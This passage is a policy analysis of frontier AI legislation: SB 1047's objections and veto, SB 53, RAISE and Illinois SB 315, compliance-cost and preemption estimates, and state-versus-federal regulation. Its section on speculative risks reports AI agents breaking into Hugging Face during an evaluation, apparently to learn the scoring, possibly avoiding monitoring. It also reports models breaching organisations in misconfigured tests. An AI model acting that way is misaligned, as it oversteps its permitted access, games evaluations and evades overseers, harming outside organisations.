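Andreessen Horowitz relied on the second version when it argued on 2 August that the duty applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it. But the committee had assured the open-source community in its own analysis that downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch. Brookings considers the wording ambiguous because the bill counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, and derivatives had to be under the developer's control. Lofgren and Li therefore had some basis for their reading in early August, but none by the end of the month.

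Under the final text, a developer that had released a model's parameters had to be able to stop its own copies and any continuing training. It didn't have to be able to stop copies on other people's computers, so a university lab could have kept running a copy it had downloaded.

Lofgren's entrepreneur was still at some risk if she rented access to a model instead of downloading it, because a developer could switch off a model it hosted. But a company that hosts a model can already do that without any law. SB 1047 added a requirement to plan for a shutdown. The developer had to publish the conditions under which it would carry one out, subject to redactions, and consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The August amendments also removed full shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies a court could order, though a court could still have issued other orders with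 a similar effect.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that every model would need a kill switch, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. The bill's text doesn't support this. The thresholds depended on computing power and its price at the start of training, and a company would presumably know beforehand that it was about to spend $100 million on computing for one model.

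### Liability for what others do with a model

The liability objection to SB 1047 was stronger than the shutdown objection, and the amendments did not remove it. Lofgren wrote that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when someone else misused the technology, and that developers would therefore stop releasing open models. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, made the same argument, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, who expected the bill to produce "a more dangerous, less safe world".

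The final text made developers responsible for some misuse by other people. Before releasing a model, a developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The tests had to account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

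This was narrower than liability for "any misuse", which is how Midha described it. He compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for every accident in a car that the driver had modified. Under the final text, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had itself broken a duty. Critical harms also excluded some cases altogether:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere;
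- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model added nothing material to what the software could do;
- harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

Calvin gives the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The developer of the safe model would not be liable. A developer whose model had given the criminal real help might be, if it had been careless. (Midha's complaint fits an earlier draft better. Brookings notes that under the May version, someone could have altered another company's model indefinitely without taking on the liability for it.)

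Developers of open-weight models can't count on their safeguards lasting. Brookings reports that in 2024 a determined person could strip them from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Once a company has published a model's parameters, it can't monitor users or repair a weakness the way a company that hosts its model can. If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, reasonable care could mean not publishing it.

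The final definitions count a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the $2.50 copy seems to fall outside the term. This looks like a drafting slip, and it probably would not have helped the developer much, because the original model could still have "materially enabled" the harm.

Lofgren was right that the bill gave developers a reason to hold back some open models. Her prediction that they would stop releasing open models goes further than the text supports, since the duty mattered only for models above the thresholds that could contribute to a catastrophe. She accepted that dangerous capabilities might justify such a precaution but thought the evidence pointed the other way, citing a July 2024 report in which a federal agency advised against restricting open models for the time being. Brookings adds that the bill made a difference only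 where existing law did not already require similar care, and nobody had tested in court whether it did in a case like this.

### Punishing misuse instead of development

Some opponents thought redrafting could not fix the bill because it regulated the wrong people. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and penalties for malicious users instead. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a group of trade associations, likewise asked for laws that hold bad actors directly responsible. Andrew Ng called it a basic mistake to regulate a technology rather than its applications. He compared AI models to electric motors, which have far more good uses than bad ones.

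Andreessen Horowitz made the legal side of this argument, noting that federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. The firm added that technology companies have historically been free to research and build, with regulation starting only when a product reached consumers. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began, even on a developer that never sold its model.

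The description of the bill is accurate, and criminal laws against misuse do exist, but they may not be enough. A criminal law deters people who fear punishment and lets the state imprison those it catches. It does less to stop an attacker who expects to die or lives abroad, and a conviction after an epidemic comes too late for the victims. Ng's comparison also leaves out how dangerous the misuses are. A motor can do only limited harm, whereas SB 1047 concerned models that could help kill large numbers of people. If there are no such models, the bill's strictest clause, the ban on release, would never have applied to anyone.

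Wiener replied that existing law already covers developers as well as criminals. Anyone injured by a model can sue its developer for negligence in California and most other states, whatever the model cost. Andreessen Horowitz answered that this liability is limited in practice, because most software comes with a contract, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely economic loss where a contract exists.

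That answer works well for a business customer who loses money when a model fails, but poorly for the victims SB 1047 was meant to protect. If a stranger uses a model to help poison someone, the victim has no contract with the developer, and her loss is not purely economic. Her case would still be hard, because she would have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness contributed to a crime someone else chose to commit.

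The claim that SB 1047 added little liability is also a problem for its supporters. Wiener called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than what developers already faced, and Brookings wrote that the bill largely clarified an existing duty. If they were right, the liability clauses could not have been very burdensome, but they would not have added much protection either. The stronger case for the bill rests on tests before release and a state official who can act before anyone is hurt, neither of which a negligence suit can provide.

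### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) made a different version of the wrong-target argument. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, but he did not propose leaving developers alone.

He argued that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

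The first point is an argument for a broader law, or one with a better measure of danger, not for leaving developers unregulated. It was also more about the future than the facts of 2024, since Newsom wrote only that dangerous small models "may emerge".

The second point works well for AI whose risk depends on where it is installed, such as a program that screens job applicants or recommends medical treatment, because a regulator can set rules for those places. It works badly for the harms in SB 1047. A rule based on the setting would miss a person who asks for help with a pathogen from his bedroom, using the same general-purpose chatbot that others use to write emails. The bill's duties applied once to each model rather than separately to each of its functions, so including "basic functions" made them no heavier.

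Newsom also disagreed with other opponents who said there was "no problem here to solve", so citing his veto as proof that the risks were imaginary misreads it. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects companies by size, regardless of where their models are used, so his objection about size applies to it too. SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers, and it followed the report of the expert group he had convened, so he may have been willing to accept a rough threshold for lighter duties. But if the veto message is a reason to oppose a later bill's threshold, it is also a reason to oppose SB 53's.

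### Were the risks speculative?

Several opponents said in 2024 that SB 1047 addressed dangers that did not exist. NetChoice and its allies called the harms "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had used such a model to cause a mass-casualty event. Midha described the safety concerns as "largely science fiction". Lofgren, more cautiously, saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties or weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also thought the science of testing was too immature to support legal duties.

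Wiener cited warnings from people who had tested the models. One expert, who had found such tools useless a year earlier, now thought they were "quite good". The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic had also named such weapons as a potential threat. These forecasts and early signs did not show that any model available in 2024 could enable a catastrophe.

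Wiener also denied that the bill was about human extinction. He had a fair case, because its text lists weapons, cyberattacks and crimes committed by a model with little human oversight. But opponents had some basis for the association, since the Assembly committee that approved the bill had praised it as a response to the loss of control of AI systems "potentially resulting in human extinction".

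The legislature was also addressing existing harms. Wiener listed nine other California bills on matters such as deepfakes and discrimination, and said that about 30 AI bills were still pending. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto.

By 2026 it had become much harder to claim that such risks were purely theoretical. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to *Anthropic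 says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

The developers' own assessments have changed too. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The finding on weapons is more mixed. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Such ratings deserve some caution because a company may gain from making its product sound powerful, but the evidence from the intrusions doesn't depend on them.

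These events show that AI agents can attack real organisations without anyone asking them to. They don't show that a model can cause mass casualties, so they don't refute NetChoice's narrower statement about mass-casualty events. The July intrusion resembled one kind of critical harm defined in SB 1047, in which a model with limited oversight does something that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, it would also have had to cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

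A law that punished only malicious users would not have covered the intrusion, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during the company's own test and no malicious user was involved. Criminal laws against hacking generally require intent, which is hard to establish when a company's agents do something it had not planned. Newsom's criterion would also have been hard to apply, since nobody had deployed the system in a high-risk setting.

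It is much harder to say that a particular bill would have stopped the intrusion. SB 1047's ban on risky releases did not cover "reasonable evaluation" of a model, which is roughly what OpenAI was doing. Its cybersecurity and shutdown requirements did apply before and during training. They might have led to better isolation, but OpenAI might also have documented its isolation measures and still had them fail. SB 53, in force since January 2026, did not prevent the intrusion.

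Some incident laws might not have required a report on the July intrusion. Illinois counts a loss of control only if it injures someone, and the intrusion apparently injured nobody. It might still qualify under the separate provision on models that deceive their developers, depending on what the agents did to avoid monitoring. SB 1047's broader wording covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

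Lofgren's complaint that safety testing was immature has held up better than the claim that the risks were imaginary. Wiener answered that waiting for complete standards would mean never legislating, and the final bill required developers only to "consider" outside guidance. Still, when companies misconfigure their own safety tests, outsiders have reason to doubt how much those tests can establish.

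### Which objections still apply

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly punish large developers for failing to disclose information or to follow their own frameworks. None of the three contains SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Many of the 2024 objections therefore barely apply to these laws, though the objection to regulating developers at all is as relevant as before.

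| Objection from 2024 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | No. Penalties are civil | No. Penalties are civil | No. Penalties are civil |
| A shutdown duty would harm open-weight models | No such duty | No such duty | No such duty |
| Developers would be liable for other people's misuse | No new liability for the misuse itself | No new liability for the misuse itself | No new liability for the misuse itself |
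| The law should punish harmful use, not development | Still applies, though the duties are lighter | Still applies, though the duties are lighter | Still applies, with audits as an extra duty |
| Size is a poor guide to danger | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| The risks are speculative | Much weaker for cyberattacks; still open for mass-casualty weapons | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
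| Nobody has settled standards for judging safety | Matters less, because companies write their own frameworks | Matters less, for the same reason | Matters more, because auditors must judge compliance from 2028 |

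## Compliance costs, companies leaving, and competition with China

The text of a bill shows whether a developer could go to prison under it, but what the bill would cost has to be estimated. When a large number appears in testimony or a news story, the first step is to find the original estimate and see who produced it. The next is to check which law the author modelled, what the author assumed, and what the comparison case was. The comparison case tends to get the least attention, though it can account for most of the total.

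### The $600 billion estimate

In late 2025, Congress was reportedly considering a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state AI laws. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, wrote the estimate and published enough of his arithmetic for others to check it.

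Wagener modelled the effect of removing all state laws that target AI. He counted 1,134 such bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using a list last updated on 10 July. SB 53 became law that September and RAISE in December, so neither can be among the 131. Frontier safety bills made up about 1% of the year's AI bills, by MultiState's count.

Added tax revenue makes up $561 billion of the $600 billion. For this part, Wagener started from a projection by Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, that generative AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Arnon works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Wagener phased the 1.5% in evenly over ten years and applied it to the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) forecast of GDP, which gives about $3.24 trillion of extra output in total. Federal revenue has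 averaged 17.3% of GDP, so

0.173 × $3.24 trillion ≈ $561 billion.

The multiplication is right, but Wagener misapplies Arnon's comparison. Arnon compared an economy with generative AI to one without it, and Wagener treated that gap as the difference between having preemption and not having it. That would be correct only if AI added nothing to GDP through 2035 unless Congress overrode the states. Wagener himself writes only that without preemption, adoption would "likely slow significantly".

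Arnon's method doesn't support it either, because state law isn't a variable in his calculation. He estimated that AI could do tasks accounting for 40% of GDP, that businesses would find 23% of those tasks worth automating, and that doing so would cut labour costs by about 25%, rising later to 40%. He then adjusted for the speed of adoption, based on earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing. He also cites a survey in which 26.4% of workers used generative AI at work in late 2024, when there was no preemption. States enacted more than 100 AI laws that year, according to Perault and Ramaswamy.

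The CBO also expects AI to add to growth under current law. Its February 2026 forecast includes a small productivity gain from AI, as Gaudette and Moller (2026) note in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, written for the think tank Third Way. They estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035. Arnon's "very preliminary" figure is $400 billion in lower deficits over ten years. Both figures are smaller than the revenue Wagener credits to preemption alone, though the comparison is rough because they measure borrowing, not revenue. Growth can also raise spending. A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, lists higher interest rates and longer lives among AI's possible effects on the budget.

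Wagener may well have underestimated how much AI itself could add to federal revenue. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports a Yale team's estimate that rapid AI-driven growth would raise federal revenue by $216 billion in 2030, although slow growth would change it little. Wagener's figure for that year is $47 billion, all of which he mistakenly credits to preemption.

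Wagener had published a much lower total six months earlier. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion, of which $204 billion was tax revenue. The tax figure then nearly tripled because he used a different growth forecast and let the gains build up from year to year. He hadn't found any new evidence that state laws were slowing adoption.

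### Rerunning the estimate

The remaining $39 billion comes from savings on procurement. The federal government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services, such as consulting and accounting. Wagener assumed that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive and that preemption would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving on that spending.

Wagener explicitly assumes that preemption raises AI adoption by 20%, and applying that assumption to the tax revenue makes a big difference. If AI adds 1.5% to GDP by 2035 with state laws in place, and preemption raises both adoption and the economic gain by the same fraction *a*, then preemption adds *a* × $561 billion in revenue. The table below illustrates this with Wagener's 20% and smaller, invented percentages.

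| Extra adoption due to preemption | Added tax revenue | Procurement savings | Total through 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published: all of AI's gain for revenue, 20% for procurement | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| 20% for both | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |
| 5% for both | $28 billion | $10 billion | $38 billion |
| 1% for both | $6 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |

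Making the calculation consistent by itself cuts the total by three-quarters. The $39 billion may also be too high, because the calculation works only if "20%" means that another fifth of all workers start using AI. If 26.4% of workers already use it, a 20% increase in users is only about 5% of the workforce, and the saving falls to about $10 billion.

All these figures cover every state AI law combined. SB 53 puts no duties on businesses that only use AI, so it could slow adoption only indirectly, for instance by making models more expensive or delaying their release. Yet the industry still cited the $600 billion figure a year later, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that it rested on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

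### What compliance might cost

Two other figures in the debate also come from laws of a different kind, so they are no guide to the cost of SB 53 or RAISE. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of SB 205, which deals with algorithmic discrimination. Perault and Ramaswamy quote a legislative estimate that California's AB 1018, which is about disparate impacts, could cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

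An estimate of compliance costs for those two laws would have to count only the costs they add. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, so part of the work would have happened anyway. Supporters have to exclude that work from their estimates of the benefits too. The cost estimate would also have to separate large developers from the smaller ones with lighter duties, and an estimate for Illinois would have to include the cost of the audit.

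As a hypothetical example, suppose a large developer needs ten extra staff at $400,000 each and $1 million of outside legal advice, which totals $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Suppose also that a startup with the lighter duties pays $100,000 for help with its transparency reports. If it has $40 million in revenue and spent $90 million training its model, the help costs 0.25% of revenue and about 0.1% of the training budget. Real costs could be several times higher and still be a small share of revenue for the big companies, but a company just over the threshold would notice the increase.

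Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that startups would suffer most because they spend most of their money on computing, "leaving little for lawyers". Its evidence was a news article about why OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year, but OpenAI is not typical of startups with little money for lawyers. The general point is still sound, because a fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's budget.

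Besides the expense, Perault and Ramaswamy worry that assessing catastrophic risks will take staff away from fixing routine safety problems that affect more people. This could happen even at a rich company if few people understand its models. To test this, someone would have to find out who writes the reports and what they would otherwise be doing.

### The lesson from Europe's privacy law

To support their claim that process-heavy rules favour big companies, Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. The words they quote come from a 2022 working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*.

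Chen and colleagues used data on about 700,000 companies with patents in 61 countries. They measured each company's exposure to the GDPR by the share of output that its industry in its country sold to the EU in 2010. They then compared how profits and sales changed at more and less exposed companies after enforcement began in 2018. Profits fell by 8% on average and sales by 2%.

The 12% matches their result for small technology companies (fewer than 500 employees), whose profits fell about four percentage points more than the average. They found no statistically significant effect for large technology companies. Across all industries, the difference between small and large companies was only about one percentage point, so quoting the 12% without the word "technology" is misleading.

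A newer version of the paper, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), left out companies based in the EU and counted only sales to consumers when measuring exposure. It found no significant effect on profits across all industries. At technology companies with high exposure, profits fell by 2.1% and sales didn't change. The effect on profits was no longer significant from 2019, which suggests that much of the cost was a one-off. The two papers measure exposure differently, so the 8% and 2.1% figures aren't directly comparable. But the later paper had been peer reviewed and was more than a year old when Perault and Ramaswamy wrote.

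Frey and Presidente don't necessarily consider the link between the GDPR and profits causal, and they warn that their data contain too many large, productive companies to be ideal for questions about company size. Small companies lost about two points more than large ones when they defined size by number of employees, but there was no difference when they defined it by sales.

This evidence may apply only partly to SB 53. The GDPR covers companies of any size that target European consumers, while SB 53 gives most small companies no duties and small frontier developers only the lighter ones. If compliance costs hurt small companies most, that is a reason to exempt them, as California did for most of them.

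Companies that a law doesn't bind may still bear some of its cost. Frey and Presidente found that companies relying on technology imported from the EU also lost profits, apparently because their suppliers passed on the cost of the GDPR. A startup that rents a frontier model is in a similar position, but the amount passed on should be smaller. The GDPR made personal data more expensive to collect and use, while SB 53 requires a set of documents for each model, regardless of how many customers use it.

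### Would companies leave California?

In its letter to Senator Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would push technology companies out of the state. It noted that California ranked ninth for new tech businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had recently lost tech jobs. It also named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities elsewhere. The news stories it cited date from 2020 and 2021, and the one about "HP" concerns Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company. Apple had announced a campus in North Carolina but hadn't left California. These examples predate the dispute over frontier AI bills, though they may show that California is an expensive or difficult place to do business.

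Wiener had answered that the duties would apply to business done in California, so a company couldn't escape them by moving to Texas. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that state law presumptively stops at the border. A year later, Perault and Ramaswamy argued for the same firm that under RAISE, a developer with no New York customers could still be liable if someone else used its model there. The bills are different, but it is hard to argue both that companies will leave and that the law reaches too far, because a company gains less by moving if the law still applies to it.

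Wiener's answer on this point fits the enacted laws, which require developers to publish a safety plan and apply wherever the developer is based. A developer could avoid them only by withholding its models from users in California, New York and Illinois, which Illinois lawmakers estimate make up 40% of the national AI market.

Companies do sometimes withhold products from a market, though. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently said they would hold back AI products in the European Union because of its regulations. That is a better precedent than a new headquarters in Texas, but still not a close one, because the article on Apple described a possible delay caused by the EU's law on big technology companies, not an AI safety law.

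Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have kept producing new frontier models, and both have backed further state bills, including the stricter one in Illinois. This suggests that they aren't trying to leave. But it doesn't address the investors' main worry, which was about startups, and large companies may welcome rules that are harder for their rivals to meet.

Investment totals and counts of open-weight releases can also mislead. A few very large deals can dominate a year's investment in California and hide trouble among startups. Very few models reach 10^26 operations, so a change of strategy at one company could make open-weight releases at that level appear to rise or fall sharply.

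Even a complete record would not isolate the law's effect. AI demand, chip prices and investor mood also influence where companies build and what they release, and all three changed during the same months. Companies in other states aren't a clean comparison group, because SB 53 also binds them if they serve Californians. Some companies will have adjusted before January, since the GDPR studies found profits falling a year or more before enforcement began. Others may be waiting to see whether Congress overrides the states. Supporters and opponents of SB 53 therefore can't tell whether it did harm just from a boom or slump in California.

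Individual companies' decisions would be more informative. If a developer offered a model in Texas but withheld it in California, New York and Illinois, state law would be the obvious explanation. A company's claim that it moved its headquarters because of SB 53 would be more doubtful, since it would still have the same duties after the move.

### The China argument

Andreessen Horowitz also warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with American ones, and that this made 2024 the worst time for new burdens. CCIA lists beating China among the benefits of preemption. A state law would help China in this way only if it slowed American developers, the delay was long enough to matter, and Chinese developers gained from it.

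The firm's evidence was a July 2024 New York Times article about China closing the gap. No state had a frontier AI law in force at that time, so such laws could not have been helping Chinese developers catch up. The article is also too old to show how close the race is in 2026. Even a current figure for the gap would show only how much a delay might matter, not whether a state law causes one.

Whether a law slows developers depends on what it requires. SB 1047's ban on risky releases could have delayed a launch for months or blocked it. SB 53 has no such ban, and a developer can write most of its transparency report while it tests the model. The Illinois audit isn't a condition of release. These laws could still slow research by diverting money or staff, and Frey and Presidente give some support to that idea. They found that companies affected through their European suppliers spent more on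 research and development after the GDPR, apparently to cope with it.

The effect of a delay on the American lead depends on both its size and its type. Suppose American developers are 26 weeks ahead of Chinese developers (an invented figure). If paperwork makes every release three weeks late, the lead falls to 23 weeks and stays there, because the delay doesn't build up from one model to the next. But if a law slows research itself by a fraction *s*, the lead shrinks by about 52 × *s* weeks every year. At 2% that is roughly one week a year. At 10% it is about five weeks a year, and the lead would be gone in five years.

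For the China argument to be serious, a law would have to slow research by several percent. Compliance spending is unlikely to do that. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and loses $5 million of it to compliance, as in the example above, the loss is 0.05%. Even if progress slowed in proportion, the lead would shrink by about four hours a year. Diverting a few irreplaceable researchers could do more damage, and evidence of that would support opponents' case better than citing legal bills.

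A delay would not automatically help Chinese developers, either. SB 53 formally applies to a Chinese company that trains a model above the threshold and offers it to Californians, though the state would find it harder to collect a penalty from one. Chinese companies would benefit mainly if customers switched to them during the delay, but those customers could switch to another American developer instead. Andreessen Horowitz raised a more direct risk, that developers could move abroad, including to China, but it named none that had done so or planned to.

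A safety law could even work against Chinese developers. The frameworks that SB 53 requires must cover the security of model weights, and a rival that steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it. If the law leads companies to guard their weights better, it could help preserve an American lead. Supporters who make this argument would need to show that companies tightened security because of the law rather than because they already feared theft.

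## Whether Congress or the states should act

A common objection to state frontier bills is that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. People who make it complain that a single state shouldn't write rules for the whole country, and that states will write many different rules, a "patchwork" that is expensive to follow. These complaints conflict, because there is no patchwork if every company follows California's law, and no single state sets the rules for the country if each state goes its own way. A person can believe both about different laws, but they call for different remedies, so it helps to ask which one she means.

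Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued for federal rules in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, they wrote, so protection shouldn't depend on where people live. This argument favors residents of states without a law as much as it favors the companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, doubted the need for universal preemption but found the case for federal regulation strongest in model development, because it is a national industry and the federal government is building unusual expertise in it.

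Bullock (2026) argues for federal action on practical grounds in *Congress Should Do Something*. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors, but the developers choose and pay them, so he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. He says a federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards, but doubts that Illinois has the staff to do so. He also points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

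The usual reply is that Congress has passed no such law, and that the states have copied one another. Davis Wright Tremaine says the three frontier laws use the same core template, and Bullock calls their transparency duties substantially identical. Lawyers still disagree about what to call the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an addition to "an emerging patchwork", while the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that the three states have in effect created a national standard.

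### How to check a patchwork count

People who warn of a patchwork often cite the number of state AI bills. The trade association CCIA included a tally for 2025 in its $600 billion estimate. New York University's Center on Technology Policy publishes a separate count. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) updates that count to July.

| Who counted | Period | AI bills introduced | AI laws enacted | Data-centre laws, counted separately |
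|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | 2025, from a list last updated on 10 July | 1,134 | 131 | Not given |
| New York University | 2025, to 1 July | Not given | 121 | 27 |
| New York University | All of 2025 | Not given | 159 | 37 |
| New York University | 2026, to 1 July | Not given | 109 | 28 |

Most of the gap between CCIA's 131 and the university's 159 comes from timing. CCIA's list stopped in July, and the university had counted 121 laws by about the same date. The remaining difference of ten could come from bills signed in early July or from different definitions of an AI law. The definition matters a lot, since including data-centre laws would have raised the university's 2025 total to 196.

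Of the 1,134 bills in the larger count, about 12% had become law when CCIA's list ended, and nobody has to comply with the rest. A company may still pay someone to track those bills, but that costs much less than complying with them would.

Hardly any of the enacted laws concern frontier developers. In 2025 there were two, SB 53 and RAISE, or about 1% of the university's 159. The university's 109 laws for 2026 don't include SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed five days after the cut-off. They may include New York's amendment to RAISE, but it made that law more like California's. Most of the 2026 activity was on other subjects. Brennen counts 14 laws on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI, along with laws on professional licensing and prices adjusted by algorithms.

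These other laws could still be a burden. A company that sells chatbots or insurance software in thirty states has more reason to complain than a frontier developer that must follow three similar laws. The laws also accumulate, although some replace older ones, as Colorado's did in May 2026. But stopping a frontier bill would relieve very little of that burden.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave an example of conflicting rules at a debate in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said some laws require a website to verify its users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it could use to do so. This is a real difficulty, but it comes from online safety law and has nothing to do with SB 53.

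### Where the three laws conflict and where they repeat

Two laws conflict when obeying one means breaking the other, and they duplicate each other when a company has to do the same thing twice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with a federal draft and gives most of the details needed to tell conflict from duplication.

| Duty of a large developer | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Can it obey all three? |
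|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably with one document |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes, by reporting within 72 hours |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, by hiring one |
| Keep ownership and business details on file with the state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with two filings |
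| Highest civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations | Doesn't arise |

None of these differences is a conflict. Suppose a developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March. New York and Illinois must have a report by noon on 4 March, and California by 16 March. If the developer sends all three the same report on 3 March, it has met every deadline. It still has to check three definitions of an incident and use three reporting systems, which is tedious but not impossible. (In all three states, an incident that puts lives in imminent danger calls for a faster warning.)

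A patchwork of state rules could develop later. Bullock notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under RAISE, whereas the Illinois act gives state agencies no explicit power to do so. If New York and California came to require different formats for safety frameworks, a single document might no longer satisfy both. A second state might also require a different kind of audit. Opponents who predict this have a reasonable worry, but it concerns future rules rather than current ones.

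The similarity of the laws is a weaker answer to the first complaint, that one state is making rules for everyone. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours is following a deadline that New York and Illinois chose. Texans, who had no vote on that deadline, may benefit from it or bear some of the cost.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all let a developer meet certain state duties by meeting a federal standard instead. A state agency must first find that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent, and the developer must then file a declaration that it will rely on it. A developer that later violates the federal standard also violates state law. This option covers only incident reports in California and New York, but extends to safety frameworks and audits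 in Illinois. The clauses would reduce duplication without preemption, but the states would decide what counts as equivalent, and so far no federal standard exists for them to judge.

### Members of Congress and the White House step in

On 15 August 2024, eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters, wrote to Governor Newsom to oppose SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi followed the next day with a statement that called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Encode Justice, the youth group that had co-sponsored the bill, publicly disagreed. The members of Congress had no vote on a state bill, though they all represented Californians. They objected mainly to the bill's contents, and Pelosi wanted California to produce legislation that could serve as a model for the nation. Her opposition to SB 1047 is therefore poor evidence that she wanted states to stay out of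 AI.

In 2025 the argument shifted to whether states should have AI laws at all. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on most state laws specific to AI. A later compromise would have cut it to five years, but it failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, warned that the moratorium would block many state measures, including frontier bills such as RAISE. Bullock writes that it would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

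In that vote, senators rejected a long ban on state AI laws that offered no federal rules in exchange. The vote doesn't prove that nearly every senator supports such laws, though people now cite it as proof. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who forced the vote, has since proposed her own national AI framework, so at least one opponent of the moratorium was open to a federal approach.

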